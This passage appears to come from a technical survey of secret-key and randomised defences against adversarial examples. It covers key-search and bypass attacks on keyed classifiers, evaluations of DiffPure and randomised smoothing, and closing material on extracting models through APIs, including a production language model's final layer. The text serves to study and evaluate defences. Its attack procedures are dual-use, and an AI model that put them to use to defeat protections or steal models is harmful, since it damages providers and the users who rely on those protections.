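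This works well against an attacker who has obtained one model and wants to attack the others. If t in the coin game falls from 80 to 20, switching becomes worthwhile. It works less well against an attacker who has several of the models and attacks them together. Suppose training has made the gradients of n models equally strong and all at right angles to one another. A step in the direction of their sum still raises every model's loss, by 1/√n of what a step of the same size tailored to that model would achieve. That is 71% for two models and 32% for ten. Because the attacker can change each picture only by a limited amount, this makes the attack harder, but an attack that fools all the models may still be possible. Ahmed and colleagues recommend training for diverse gradients and planned to test it, but they also cite two earlier studies that found diverse ensembles ineffective.

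Training the models to differ from one another does not necessarily make them differ from a surrogate that an attacker trains independently. A company that replaced a disjoint pool every night would also have to keep each new pool disjoint from the earlier ones, or some old attacks would work again.

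## Image classifiers with a secret key

A pool of ten models takes a lot of training, and the choice among them is a secret of about three bits. Other researchers have followed Kerckhoffs's principle more closely by publishing the whole method and keeping only a long key secret. The key determines how the system scrambles each picture before classifying it. The owner trains the classifier on pictures scrambled with the same key, so it can still recognise them. An attacker without the key can't work out what the classifier receives.

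In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) proposed a simple version for greyscale pictures of 28 × 28 pixels. The key sets one random order for the 784 pixels, and the system rearranges every picture into that order. The attacker may know the design, have the training pictures and see the label of any picture they submit, but cannot look inside the system, where the key and the rearranged pictures are. Taran and colleagues wanted every product, such as each self-driving car, to have its own key.

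The attacks appear to have been built on ordinary classifiers and then tried on keyed ones, so the experiment measured how well they transferred. One form of the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the ordinary digit classifier every time, but the keyed classifier mislabelled only 8.6% of the altered digits, compared with 3% of unaltered ones. The fast gradient sign attack was more effective on pictures of clothing, raising the keyed classifier's error rate from 11.2% to 27.5%.

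Taran and colleagues did not try to guess the key. They considered this infeasible because the key is as long as the picture. The key has 784! possible orders, or about 6,400 bits.

### Shuffling within small blocks

Rearranging a whole picture destroys the shapes in it. This does little harm with handwritten digits, but AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, found that a classifier trained this way labelled only 65% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and 10% of those in ImageNet. Their own method shuffles each small part of the picture separately:

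1. It cuts a photograph of 32 × 32 pixels into 64 blocks of 4 × 4 pixels.
2. It writes out each block as a list. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the list has 48 numbers.
3. It uses the key to generate one random order and rearranges the list of every block into that order.
4. It puts the blocks back where they were and passes the picture to the classifier.

AprilPyone and Kiya tried two other ways of scrambling a block. *Bit flipping* inverts half of the 48 numbers, so 0 becomes 255 and 255 becomes 0. *FFX encryption* replaces half of the numbers with the output of a small cipher. In both, the key determines which half changes.

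In the first test, a classifier with FFX encryption correctly labelled 92.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and 91.5% of photographs altered by projected gradient descent, compared with 83.8% and 46.4% for a model with adversarial training. But the attacker had the keyed classifier's parameters and used a key of their own choosing, so they were attacking a system that scrambled pictures differently from the real one.

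### Why the number of keys misleads

If the system moves whole pixels, a 4 × 4 block has

16! = 16 × 15 × … × 1 ≈ 2.1 × 10^13

possible orders, which is about 44 bits. AprilPyone and Kiya move the 48 colour values separately, which gives 48!, or about 203 bits. The real number of keys may be smaller, because a random number generator that starts from a 64-bit seed can produce at most 2^64 different orders. Bit flipping has C(48, 24) ≈ 3.2 × 10^13 keys, or 45 bits.

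An attacker who has the parameters can test a key by scrambling some labelled pictures with it and checking how many the classifier gets right. At a thousand keys a second, finding the right one among the 16! possible orders would take more than 300 years on average, which seems long enough to protect a classifier in a car.

Bit flipping gave much less protection with larger blocks, even though larger blocks have many more keys. With blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, the key is about 763 bits long, yet projected gradient descent with a wrong key succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 4.6% for 4 × 4 blocks.

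Results in *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (MaungMaung and Kiya, 2021) help to explain this. The paper uses the same scrambling methods to stop thieves from using a stolen model without the key. With bit flipping in 16 × 16 blocks, the model labelled 92.7% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly with the right key and 88.3% with a random wrong one. The key made little difference to accuracy, so a thief could use the model with any key, and an attacker could build adversarial examples with that key.

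MaungMaung and Kiya measured how much accuracy a classifier loses when two entries of its shuffling key are swapped. Accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points with 4 × 4 blocks and by only 0.3 with 8 × 8 blocks. A good cipher, by contrast, produces nonsense when someone decrypts a message with a key that is wrong in a single bit, and the nonsense doesn't reveal that the key was almost right.

So an attacker can sometimes tell that a guess is nearly right, as with the substitution cipher and the four-byte mask, and then doesn't need an exponentially long search. If the attacker could reliably tell from the accuracy when one pixel of a 4 × 4 block was in its proper place, they could place the pixels one at a time, with at most 16 guesses for the first, 15 for the second and so on. That is at most 136 guesses, compared with 21 trillion for a full search.

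An attacker may also succeed without correcting a wrong key, because a single picture may fool the classifier under many keys, as with entropy reduction attacks on memory addresses.

### Guessing, averaging and searching

AprilPyone and Kiya tested several attackers who know the method and lack the key. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on CIFAR-10 with 4 × 4 blocks:

| Attack | Pixel shuffling | Bit flipping | FFX encryption |
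|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent with a wrong key | 3.3% | 4.6% | 2.0% |
| The same, after guessing keys at random and testing them | 4.5% | 3.8% | 1.2% |
| The same, averaging the gradient over 30 keys | 1.7% | 1.6% | 5.2% |
| Surrogate trained with the attacker's own key | 5.1% | 1.5% | 6.4% |
| Step-by-step search for the key | 3.7% | 77.8% | 3.3% |

Averaging works well against defences that draw new random numbers for every query. Here the owner's key stays the same, so there is no particular reason to expect an average over 30 wrong keys to give the right direction.

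The search in the last row starts from a random key. It swaps two entries, checks the classifier's accuracy on 128 pictures, and keeps the swap if the accuracy improves. A list of 48 entries has 1,128 pairs, and the search goes through them up to ten times, so it tests at most 11,280 keys. At a thousand keys a second, that takes about eleven seconds. The search defeated bit flipping, which has 32 trillion possible keys, in more than three quarters of attempts.

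AprilPyone and Kiya point out that the attacker needs the model's parameters for this search, but their own threat model allows for a stolen model. They also write that the key can't be extracted from the model, but their result for bit flipping contradicts this.

The search failed against pixel shuffling, perhaps because it started too far from the right key. Near the right key, each correct swap noticeably raises the accuracy. A random key gives an accuracy of about 20%, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes, and a single swap from there may make no visible difference.

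MaungMaung and Kiya ran a similar search against their locked models and got a different ranking. In the earlier test, FFX encryption had resisted the search better than bit flipping, but here the estimated key gave 81% accuracy for FFX encryption, 37% for bit flipping and 26% for shuffling. They explain that the encrypted values contain almost no information, so the classifier relies on the unencrypted ones, and a thief only has to find out where these are. The two experiments measured different things, since a key that lets a thief use the model may still be too inaccurate for building adversarial examples, but they show that a method can resist one simple search and be vulnerable to another.

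A thief can also retrain the stolen model to accept a key of their own. With 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 photographs, retraining gave between 40% and 55% accuracy, depending on the scrambling. With 10,000, a fifth of the training set, it gave between 83% and 87%. Some of that accuracy would come from the photographs, because anyone with 10,000 labelled photographs can train a fairly good model without stealing one.

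### Replacing the scrambler

Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, found an attack that ignores the key altogether. They call it *parametric bypass approximation* (PBA). The attacker has the classifier f, including its parameters, and the training pictures. The real system computes f(t(x)), where t is the scrambling with the secret key. The attacker proceeds as follows:

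1. They put a small trainable layer h in front of f, in the place of t.
2. They keep f fixed and adjust only h, to minimise the average of L(f(h(x)), y) over the training pictures x with correct labels y. L is the ordinary loss function.
3. They build adversarial examples on f(h(x)) with a standard attack such as projected gradient descent.
4. They submit these pictures to the real system.

The second step is ordinary training and requires neither scrambled pictures nor answers from the real system. For block shuffling, h was a single linear layer, which can represent any shuffle of a block's 48 values as a table of 48 × 48 = 2,304 numbers. A key search has to jump from one complete shuffle to another, whereas training can adjust all the numbers in the table a little at a time, using the gradient to determine the direction.

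This attack reduced the accuracy of block shuffling with 4 × 4 blocks from 97% to 0%. The attacker knew the parameters but not the key, as the rules set by AprilPyone and Kiya allowed.

Taran and colleagues had foreseen this type of attack. They warned that an attacker who sees the scrambled pictures could train a substitute for the scrambler, so they assumed that nobody can see those pictures. PBA shows that hiding the pictures is not enough when the attacker has the classifier's parameters. Hiding the parameters too would stop this attack, but they would then be a second secret, much larger than the key and harder to replace.

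### LINAC

Rusu and colleagues developed PBA while testing their own defence, *Lossy Implicit Network Activation Coding* (LINAC), which is much harder to imitate than a shuffle. For every picture, LINAC trains a small neural network from scratch to predict a pixel's colour from its position. Training stops after ten passes over the pixels, before the network has learned the picture exactly. LINAC then takes 256 intermediate values that the network computes for each pixel and passes them to the classifier in place of the pixel's three colour values.

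The key is a 64-bit number. It seeds the random number generator that sets the small network's starting parameters and the order in which it receives the pixels. A different key produces a different network, and so different intermediate values. LINAC labelled 93.1% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Encoding a picture takes about as much computing as classifying it, so the defence about doubles the computing needed for each answer.

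Rusu and colleagues first tried 100,000 random keys, each on 100 pictures. The classifier's accuracy was about 30% on average and 57% with the best key. Even the best guess is therefore far from the right key, and its score may be partly luck, because with only 100 pictures per key, chance alone could give the best of 100,000 keys an accuracy of about 50%. The researchers used the ten best keys to train ten surrogates, and also tried surrogates with no key.

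The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 photographs that the defended classifiers labelled correctly under attack. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 out of 255. A photograph counts as correctly labelled only if every attack method in the test failed on it.

| Attack | Block shuffling | LINAC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0 | 93.1 |
| Ordinary surrogate without a key | 60.7 | 81.9 |
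| Best surrogate without a key, after adversarial training | 21.2 | 39.2 |
| Ten LINAC surrogates with guessed keys | – | 75.6 |
| Ten surrogates with LINAC simplified to reconstruct the picture | – | 51.2 |
| PBA | 0.0 | 35.3 |

Ten surrogates that imitated the defence with guessed keys were less effective for the attacker than one hardened model with no key. A hardened surrogate also needs neither the key nor the stolen parameters, and it was nearly as effective against LINAC as PBA was. These results support the idea that robust models make better surrogates, at least against defences of this kind.

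With the trained layer in front of it, the LINAC classifier labelled 95.4% of ordinary photographs correctly without the key, slightly more than the owner's system did with the key. The key would therefore also fail to stop someone who steals such a classifier and has the training pictures from using it at full accuracy. MaungMaung and Kiya had assumed that a thief would have only a small part of the training set.

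Rusu and colleagues claim that LINAC hinders attacks, which it does, but not that it makes their classifier robust. When they limited the total change to a picture instead of the change to each pixel, the classifier still labelled 61% of the photographs correctly under PBA. But if PBA uses only projected gradient descent, LINAC's accuracy is 44%, about the same as the 46% that AprilPyone and Kiya measured for an adversarially trained model with no secret key. The comparison is rough because the classifiers differ, and LINAC is clearly more accurate on ordinary pictures. LINAC's figures come from its designers and date from 2022, so they are an upper limit on how well it would resist a newer attack.

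### Surrogates that have no key

Tanaka, Echizen and Kiya (2022), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples between Encrypted Models*, compared many source and target models. Their strongest attack, a refined form of projected gradient descent, gave these success rates when the target was a classifier with pixel shuffling in 4 × 4 blocks:

| Adversarial examples built on | Attacks that succeed |
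|---|---|
| A model with the same key | 100% |
| A model with a different key | 25.8% |
| An ordinary model without a key | 99.3% |

The middle row looks like good news for the defence. But an attacker can choose the last row, which also takes the least effort.

The weakness is probably less severe than the 99.3% success rate suggests. Tanaka and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 to 224 pixels across to suit one of their models. Each original pixel became a 7 × 7 square, so a 4 × 4 block covers less than one original pixel, and shuffling the pixels inside it hardly changes the picture. The success rate fell to 56% with 16 × 16 blocks, and to 24% with FFX encryption in blocks of that size. Rusu and colleagues kept the photographs at their original size. There, attacks using an ordinary surrogate model did far less damage to block shuffling, but attacks using a hardened one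 still did a great deal.

The designers of keyed defences have responded by adding more keys. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) states that "carefully designed adaptive attacks can bypass the previous defense". It proposes several secret versions of the layer that first turns small squares of the picture into numbers, so the system can choose among them at random. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024) builds on Tanaka and colleagues' finding that attacks transfer poorly between models with different keys. As with any pool of models, the ensemble helps much less if an adversarial example made using a surrogate model without a key fools most of its members.

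### Leaks and replacement

An attacker should learn nothing about a proper key from the system's answers, and the key should be easy to replace. None of these experiments recovered a key from answers alone, though an attacker with the parameters could check each guess at the key against the real system's answers.

An attacker who can submit pictures may not need the key. A car or an online service applies the right key to every picture it receives, so its outputs already reflect the scrambling. AprilPyone and Kiya excluded this case by assuming that the attacker never sees output computed with the correct key. They ran even their query-based attacks, such as SPSA, with the attacker's own key, so the low success rates are weak evidence about the security of a product that anyone can query. Tanaka and colleagues tested an attack called Square, which uses only a model's outputs. It succeeded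 every time when it could query the shuffled model with the correct key in place.

Replacing the key also takes a lot of computation, because the classifier was trained on pictures scrambled with the old key and must be retrained. AprilPyone and Kiya's CIFAR-10 classifier took 200 passes through the training pictures, and Rusu and colleagues' took 1,000. For ImageNet, AprilPyone and Kiya started from a model already trained on ordinary photographs and needed only 15 passes. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023) also starts from a pre-trained model. If that model is public, however, the attacker can start from it too, as with the cars that retrain a factory model.

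Like a new set of models in a car, a new key does less about adversarial examples from a surrogate than about a leak.

### A different key for every product

AprilPyone and Kiya's more modest argument for their defence is that each key belongs to one model, so an attacker who has worked out one key can't use the result everywhere. In *Sitatapatra*, Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019) use security cameras to illustrate the danger of reusing a classifier. A burglar can't experiment on the camera in a bank vault, but if the maker sells a cheap home camera with the same classifier, the burglar can buy one and prepare the attack on that.

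Their system, Sitatapatra, puts the key inside the network. A neural network computes many intermediate values for each picture, and the key includes a rule that each value x should satisfy, such as 2x² + 3x + 5 < 6. Training penalises values that break the rule, so ordinary pictures rarely produce them, and the device raises an alarm if a picture does. The key also sets random factors that strengthen or weaken parts of the network, which is meant to make the gradients of two devices differ. These changes add a run-time overhead of between 0.6% and 7%.

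Shumailov and colleagues built adversarial examples on one model and tried them on a second. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the second model with a key labelled about 94% of ordinary photographs correctly:

| Attack | Second model's accuracy, no keys | Second model's accuracy, different keys | Share that raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, small change | 50% | 59% | 1% |
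| Projected gradient descent | – | 61% | 0.3% |
| DeepFool | 88% | 77% | 8% |
| Carlini–Wagner, large change | 15% | 21% | 96% |

DeepFool looks for the nearest point where the model's answer changes. It made changes about five times as large on the keyed model as on the ordinary one, which may be why more of them transferred. In the two rows where the changes were of similar size, different keys raised the second model's accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points. The alarm worked very well against large changes but hardly at all against small ones, which an attacker would prefer if the picture has to look normal.

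The paper's subtitle, "Blocking the Transfer of Adversarial Samples", therefore overstates these results. With projected gradient descent, the burglar's picture would still have fooled the bank's camera more than a third of the time, almost always without an alarm. But a shared classifier with no keys would be worse, because any picture that worked on the home camera would also work in the vault. Shumailov and colleagues also say that the maker can usually trace a detected attack to the device on which the attacker prepared it, so even a key that fails to stop an attack could help identify which camera the burglar bought.

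## Fresh randomness at every query

If a system changes its secret parameters only periodically, an attacker can steal them between changes. Some systems therefore make a new random choice for every picture, for instance by adding noise to the pixels, and discard it afterwards. Copying the whole system reveals nothing about the next choice, and Carlini and colleagues accept that choice as a legitimate secret. No moving target defence can change more often than this, but an attacker may not need to predict the next choice.

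### Attacking the average

Let f(x, r) be the classifier's output for picture x when it draws the random value r. An attacker who doesn't know r can look for an altered picture x' that does badly on average over all the draws:

maximise E[L(f(x', r), y)] over all x' with D(x, x') ≤ ε,

where L is the loss, y the correct label and E the average over r. Athalye and colleagues introduced this method in 2018 as *expectation over transformation* (EOT). In practice, the attacker draws K random values of their own, computes the gradient for each, and follows the average:

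(1/K) × Σ ∇L(f(x', r_k), y), summed over k from 1 to K.

Suppose that brightening one pixel raises the loss by 1 on average, but the effect varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 5. If the effects are normally distributed, an attacker who looks at a single draw will change the pixel in the wrong direction 42% of the time. Averaging 100 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.5, and the attacker will then be wrong about 2% of the time.

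A sample of 100 draws works equally well whether there are a thousand possible draws or 2^64, because the attacker only has to estimate an average, not find one particular value. Averaging helps less if the draws have little in common, since a change that works well on average may then work poorly against any one of them.

### The same picture twenty times

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, studied an attacker who resubmits the same picture. They call the advantage this gives the attacker the "nag factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

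If a classifier labels a picture correctly with probability p on each independent try, it labels the picture correctly on all N tries with probability p^N. With p = 0.95 and N = 20, that is about 36%. The attacker therefore gets at least one wrong label about 64% of the time, without changing a pixel or knowing anything about the model.

If the owner instead draws one random value and keeps it, all 20 tries give the same answer. Out of 100 such pictures, the fixed version should label about 95 correctly however often the attacker asks, while the random version should label only about 36 correctly on all 20 tries. These figures are averages over the values the owner might have drawn. For any one picture, there is a 5% chance that the owner's value fails on every try, in which case fresh randomness would have been better.

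The fall to 36% also assumes that p is the same for every picture. If a classifier is always right on nine pictures in ten and right half the time on the tenth, its average accuracy on a single try is still 95%, but after 20 tries it falls only to 90%.

Lucas and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attempts on a defence that classifies several noisy copies of each picture and takes a vote. They ran 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture through the classifier and grouped the results into votes of various sizes. Repeated attempts brought the random version's accuracy below the fixed version's at every vote size, including the original defence's 100 copies. But an attacker who faces a fixed model can alter the picture slightly and try again, so fresh randomness harms the defence most when the attacker has no good way to improve the picture.

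### DiffPure under stronger attacks

In 2022, Nie and colleagues proposed DiffPure, which adds random noise to each incoming picture to drown out the attacker's changes. A diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step, then cleans the picture, and an ordinary classifier labels it. According to Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, the designers reported a robust accuracy (the share of attacked pictures that the system still labels correctly) of 70.6% on CIFAR-10.

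Lucas and colleagues made DiffPure reuse its noise and attacked it with a version of projected gradient descent. Robust accuracy was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% with two alternating patterns, and 88% with full randomness. Three alternating patterns did as well as full randomness. They concluded that most of the protection comes from removing the noise, and that the noise does not have to be random.

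The choice among three patterns is a secret of only 1.6 bits, and an attacker who knew the patterns could average over all three. A secret that small seems unlikely to add 21 points of real protection. More likely, the alternation disrupted the attack, because each gradient was computed on one pattern and then applied against a different one.

Later evaluations found much lower robust accuracy. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, traced part of the difference to how the gradient was computed. Computing it through the whole chain of cleaning steps takes a lot of memory, so DiffPure's designers had used a numerical method that needs less. Lee and Kim instead approximated the chain with fewer steps and computed the gradient directly. Under projected gradient descent with EOT, robust accuracy was 46.8%, compared with 74.4% using the designers'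 method. Liu and Wei cite a similar result, 45.8%, from *ADBM* (2024).

The number of tries also matters. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) criticised tests that submit each finished picture only once, because a real attacker can resubmit it. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) corrected further errors in the gradients and let the system clean each picture ten times. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 17.2% when a single wrong answer among the ten was enough for the attacker, and 39.5% when the system took a majority vote.

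Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, varied the strength of the attack. The table combines their results with the others. All of them are for CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 out of 255 per pixel:

| Test of DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: 20 steps, one draw per step | 69.0% |
| Liu and colleagues: 20 steps, average of 10 draws | 56.0% |
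| Liu and colleagues: 200 steps, average of 20 draws | 48.9% |
| Lee and Kim: 200 steps, average of 20 draws | 46.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues: majority vote of ten | 39.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues: one failure in ten is enough | 17.2% |

The last two rows used a different classifier and only 256 pictures, so small differences mean little. But the decline from the top row to the bottom is large, even though the defence hardly changed.

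### When the attacker knows the noise

Liu and Wei tested a similar defence against an attacker who knows which noise the system will use. Robust accuracy was 23.7%, compared with 59.3% under EOT and 71.9% under an attack without averaging. Liu and colleagues also found that such defences lose most of their robustness when the attacker knows the noise. Both results conflict with the 67% that Lucas and colleagues measured with a fixed pattern.

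The difference has two likely causes. Lucas and colleagues fixed the noise that DiffPure adds at the start, which they describe as its only random component. But the cleaning steps also draw random numbers, and Liu and colleagues found that a system of this type kept much of its robustness until the attacker knew the noise in both stages. Lucas and colleagues also used the published code, whose gradients Lee and Kim later found to be poor. The 67% is therefore probably too high.

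Liu and Wei also explain why averaging recovers only part of what the attacker loses. The best changes for two different noise patterns had an average cosine similarity of just 0.08. The changes found by EOT had a similarity of 0.17 with the best change for a given pattern. EOT is therefore a kind of transfer attack, since the attacker prepares a picture for the average of all the draws, and it may not work on the one the system makes.

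Liu and Wei regard the gap between 23.7% and the higher figures as gradient masking. This seems too harsh for a system that draws its noise after the picture arrives, because no attacker can know noise that doesn't exist yet. The 23.7% figure is realistic if, as Liu and colleagues note, the attacker knows the seed of the random number generator. Otherwise, a fair test would use EOT with many draws and allow the attacker as many tries as the real system does.

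The attacker can also spread changes smoothly over neighbouring pixels, so that random noise is less likely to wipe them out. Kassis and colleagues did this and limited the changes by a measure of how similar two pictures look to people. Individual pixels may change by more than the usual limit of 8 out of 255, but the pictures still look normal. DiffPure labelled at most 3.1% of the attacked CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, even with a majority vote over 128 cleaned copies. In a separate test of this attack, *TARO* (2026) measured 0.0% accuracy for a variant of DiffPure.

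Newer random defences need the same caution. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a system with random components, against a 100-step attack that averaged five random draws per step. The paper warns that people easily overestimate such defences, and DiffPure's measured robust accuracy kept falling as the number of draws rose well past five.

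*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in text. Its attack reduced the robustness of most deterministic defences to nearly 0%, but defences that randomly masked or replaced parts of the input still measured over 60%. According to the paper, the 60% figure is a loose upper limit, because the attack probably missed many inputs that would have defeated these defences.

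### One success or many

Whether fresh randomness helps an attacker depends on whether they need to succeed once or many times in a row. Suppose a picture fools a freshly drawn classifier 5% of the time. A spammer who needs to get one image past a filter will succeed within 20 tries with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Someone whose sticker has to fool a car in 20 consecutive camera frames has practically no chance if each frame gets an independent draw. Even a sticker that works 95% of the time would fool all 20 frames only 36% of the time.

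The same applies to a model that changes every night. If each new model had an independent 5% chance of mislabelling a certain picture, an attacker who submitted it once a night would have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 nights. Against a model that never changed, the chance would stay at 5%. Successive models usually share many weaknesses, as the retrained cars and the replaced pools did, so the real figure would lie between the two. Changing the model does make the picture less reliable, which matters to an attacker who wants to sell it or use it repeatedly.

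Re-randomising memory addresses never helped blind guessers in this way, because they could already try a different address each time against a fixed layout and would eventually succeed.

An owner can limit the number of tries. A login system can lock an account after ten failures, but Kassis and colleagues point out that spam and phishing filters often can't tell that someone is trying again. Taking a majority vote over several independent draws also helps on pictures that the classifier usually gets right. With p = 0.95, a majority of 11 draws is wrong about six times in a million, so an attacker with 20 tries would have only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of success. If p is below one half, the vote makes a wrong answer more likely.

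*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows that the owner can draw the random values for the vote in advance and reuse them for every query. With enough values, this gives a deterministic classifier that, with high probability, resists attack about as well as the random one. The number of values needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of attacks considered. This classifier always gives the same answer to the same picture, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting one.

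### A proof that needs no stored secret

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *randomised smoothing* (2019) uses noise to prove that no small change can alter an answer. It is the voting defence on which Lucas and colleagues tested repeated attempts. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) defines the smoothed classifier as

g(x) = the label y for which P[f(x + η) = y] is highest,

where f is an ordinary classifier and η is random noise with a normal distribution and standard deviation σ in every pixel value.

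Suppose that the winning label has probability p, and p is more than one half. No change shorter than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can then alter g's answer. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

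The proof works because a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the probability of each label can't change much. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows f, σ and the method, and it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. The attacker can't get around the guarantee by averaging over the noise, because g is already the result of an average.

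The guarantee is quite narrow. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 8 out of 255 makes a change of length 1.74, well beyond the 0.64 in the example. Kassis and colleagues note that the guarantees require thousands of noisy copies of each picture and don't cover larger changes that people still don't notice. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* also describes provable defences as often impractical because they need so much computation.

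The system estimates p from a sample, so there is always a small chance of error. The noise must be unpredictable when the attacker chooses the picture. Lucas and colleagues explain that the proof no longer applies if the owner fixes the noise and the attacker knows it, because the attacker can then look for a picture that fails on those noisy copies. In their experiments, knowing the noise gave the attacker almost no advantage once the vote included at least five copies, but other attacks might use this knowledge better. An owner who draws fresh noise for each query doesn't have to store the noise or keep it secret.

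### Can a random mixture beat every fixed classifier?

The coin game showed that choosing randomly between two models can do better than either model alone, but a fixed rule that combines them might do better still. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) defines a randomised classifier as one that assigns each picture a probability for every label. A deterministic classifier is the special case that gives one label all the probability, so the best randomised classifier is at least as good as the best deterministic one. The dispute is over whether it can be better.

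In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues proved that a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one. According to *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021), the result holds against "regularized" adversaries, who are penalised for their attacks as well as rewarded for success. On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues' random mixture labelled 55% of attacked photographs correctly, compared with 42% for adversarial training. The attack was adaptive, but DiffPure's history suggests that such figures are upper limits.

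Gnecco-Heredia and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (2023). They showed that for tasks with two labels, every randomised classifier has a deterministic counterpart that does at least as well under attack. In their setting, the attacker can make any change within the limit without a penalty, and the deterministic classifier can be any function, not only a model from the original mixture.

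For example, suppose two models decide whether a picture shows a stop sign, and a fair coin picks which one answers. The owner could instead use a fixed rule and answer "stop sign" if either model does, or only if both do. Suppose an attacker can alter a picture of a stop sign so that it fools one model but not both. The coin fails half the time, the "either" rule never fails, and the "both" rule always fails. For pictures of other signs, the "either" rule always fails and the "both" rule never does. If the attacker can fool both models at once, all three methods fail. The coin's failure rate is therefore the average of the two rules' rates, so at least one of the rules does no worse than the coin.

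The argument assumes that the attacker faces no penalty for changing the picture. An attacker facing the coin flip must choose a picture before knowing which rule will apply. With two labels and no penalty, this doesn't hurt the attacker, because the picture most likely to fool the mixture is also the best choice against each fixed rule. If larger changes are penalized more, one rule may require a small change and the other a large one, so an attacker who doesn't know which rule applies may change the picture too much or too little. Pinot and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with this argument. The argument also doesn't extend directly to tasks with more than two labels.

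A company with a pool of models usually has a narrower choice than the one in either theorem. If it can use only the models as they are, mixing may help. If it can run several models on every picture, it should also consider a fixed rule, which does not give the attacker a new chance with every attempt.

### Noise against attackers who learn from answers

Randomness is more useful against an attacker who has no copy of the model and has to learn from its answers. The attacker may submit two slightly different pictures and compare their scores. The difference is often tiny, so even a little noise can hide it. Averaging k answers reduces the noise only by a factor of √k, so halving it takes four times as many queries.

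*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes multiplying all the scores by a random factor, which leaves the winning label unchanged. The paper tested this defence and three earlier ones with the Square attack on 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. The attacker repeated each query up to ten times and averaged the results, using up to 10,000 queries per picture. The attack then succeeded almost 80% of the time against one of the earlier defences and about 70% against the other two. The paper reports that random scaling still reduced the attacker's success rate by at least about 45%. Where the owner charges for queries or limits them, the need for extra queries may be enough to stop an attack.

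*ADS-C* (2026) defends against people who copy a model by training on its answers. It avoids fresh randomness, arguing that an attacker can undo any noise that changes between queries by repeating a query and combining the answers. This works only if the noise averages out, which it often does. ADS-C therefore always distorts the answer to a given picture in the same way, so asking again reveals nothing more. The drawback is that some pictures may get a wrong answer every time.

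## Models hidden behind a query interface

Companies that sell access to a large AI model usually keep its parameters on their own servers. Customers send queries through an application programming interface (API) and get back only answers. Attackers can't extract the parameters from a device they own, as they could with a car's vision model. The provider can also change the model or the interface for every customer at once. An attacker might still break into the servers and steal the parameters, but many attacks don't require that.

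### Doing without the parameters

An attacker who prepares a picture on a surrogate model sends the hidden model only one query, the finished picture, so limiting queries doesn't help. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* calls this the most realistic kind of attack, because the attacker needs only training data, which is often public.

Other attackers submit many versions of a picture and keep the changes that move the answer in the direction they want. This is easier if the API returns a probability for every class, because they can then see even slight progress, whereas a bare label stays the same until the attack succeeds. The search can take thousands of queries per picture, which the provider can charge for, limit or monitor.

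An attacker can also try to extract the model itself. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with the formula

score = w₁ × income + w₂ × debt + b

and tells each applicant the exact score. The formula has three unknown numbers, so three suitable applications give three equations, and anyone can solve them. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that a moderate number of queries is enough to copy linear models like this one, decision trees and small neural networks very closely.

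The parameters of large networks are much harder to solve for, so attackers usually train their own model to imitate the original's answers. The copy may do the same job about as well without agreeing with the original on every input, and that is often good enough for an attack. In 2017 Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute on an API's answers and used it to build adversarial examples that also fooled the original.

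### The last layer of a language model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) describes the first extraction of exact parameters from a large commercial language model. The attack recovered one layer.

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each prompt p, it computes a list of h numbers, g(p), and multiplies it by a large table of parameters, W, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

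scores = W × g(p).

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension, h. In LLaMA 7B, whose parameters are public, h is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

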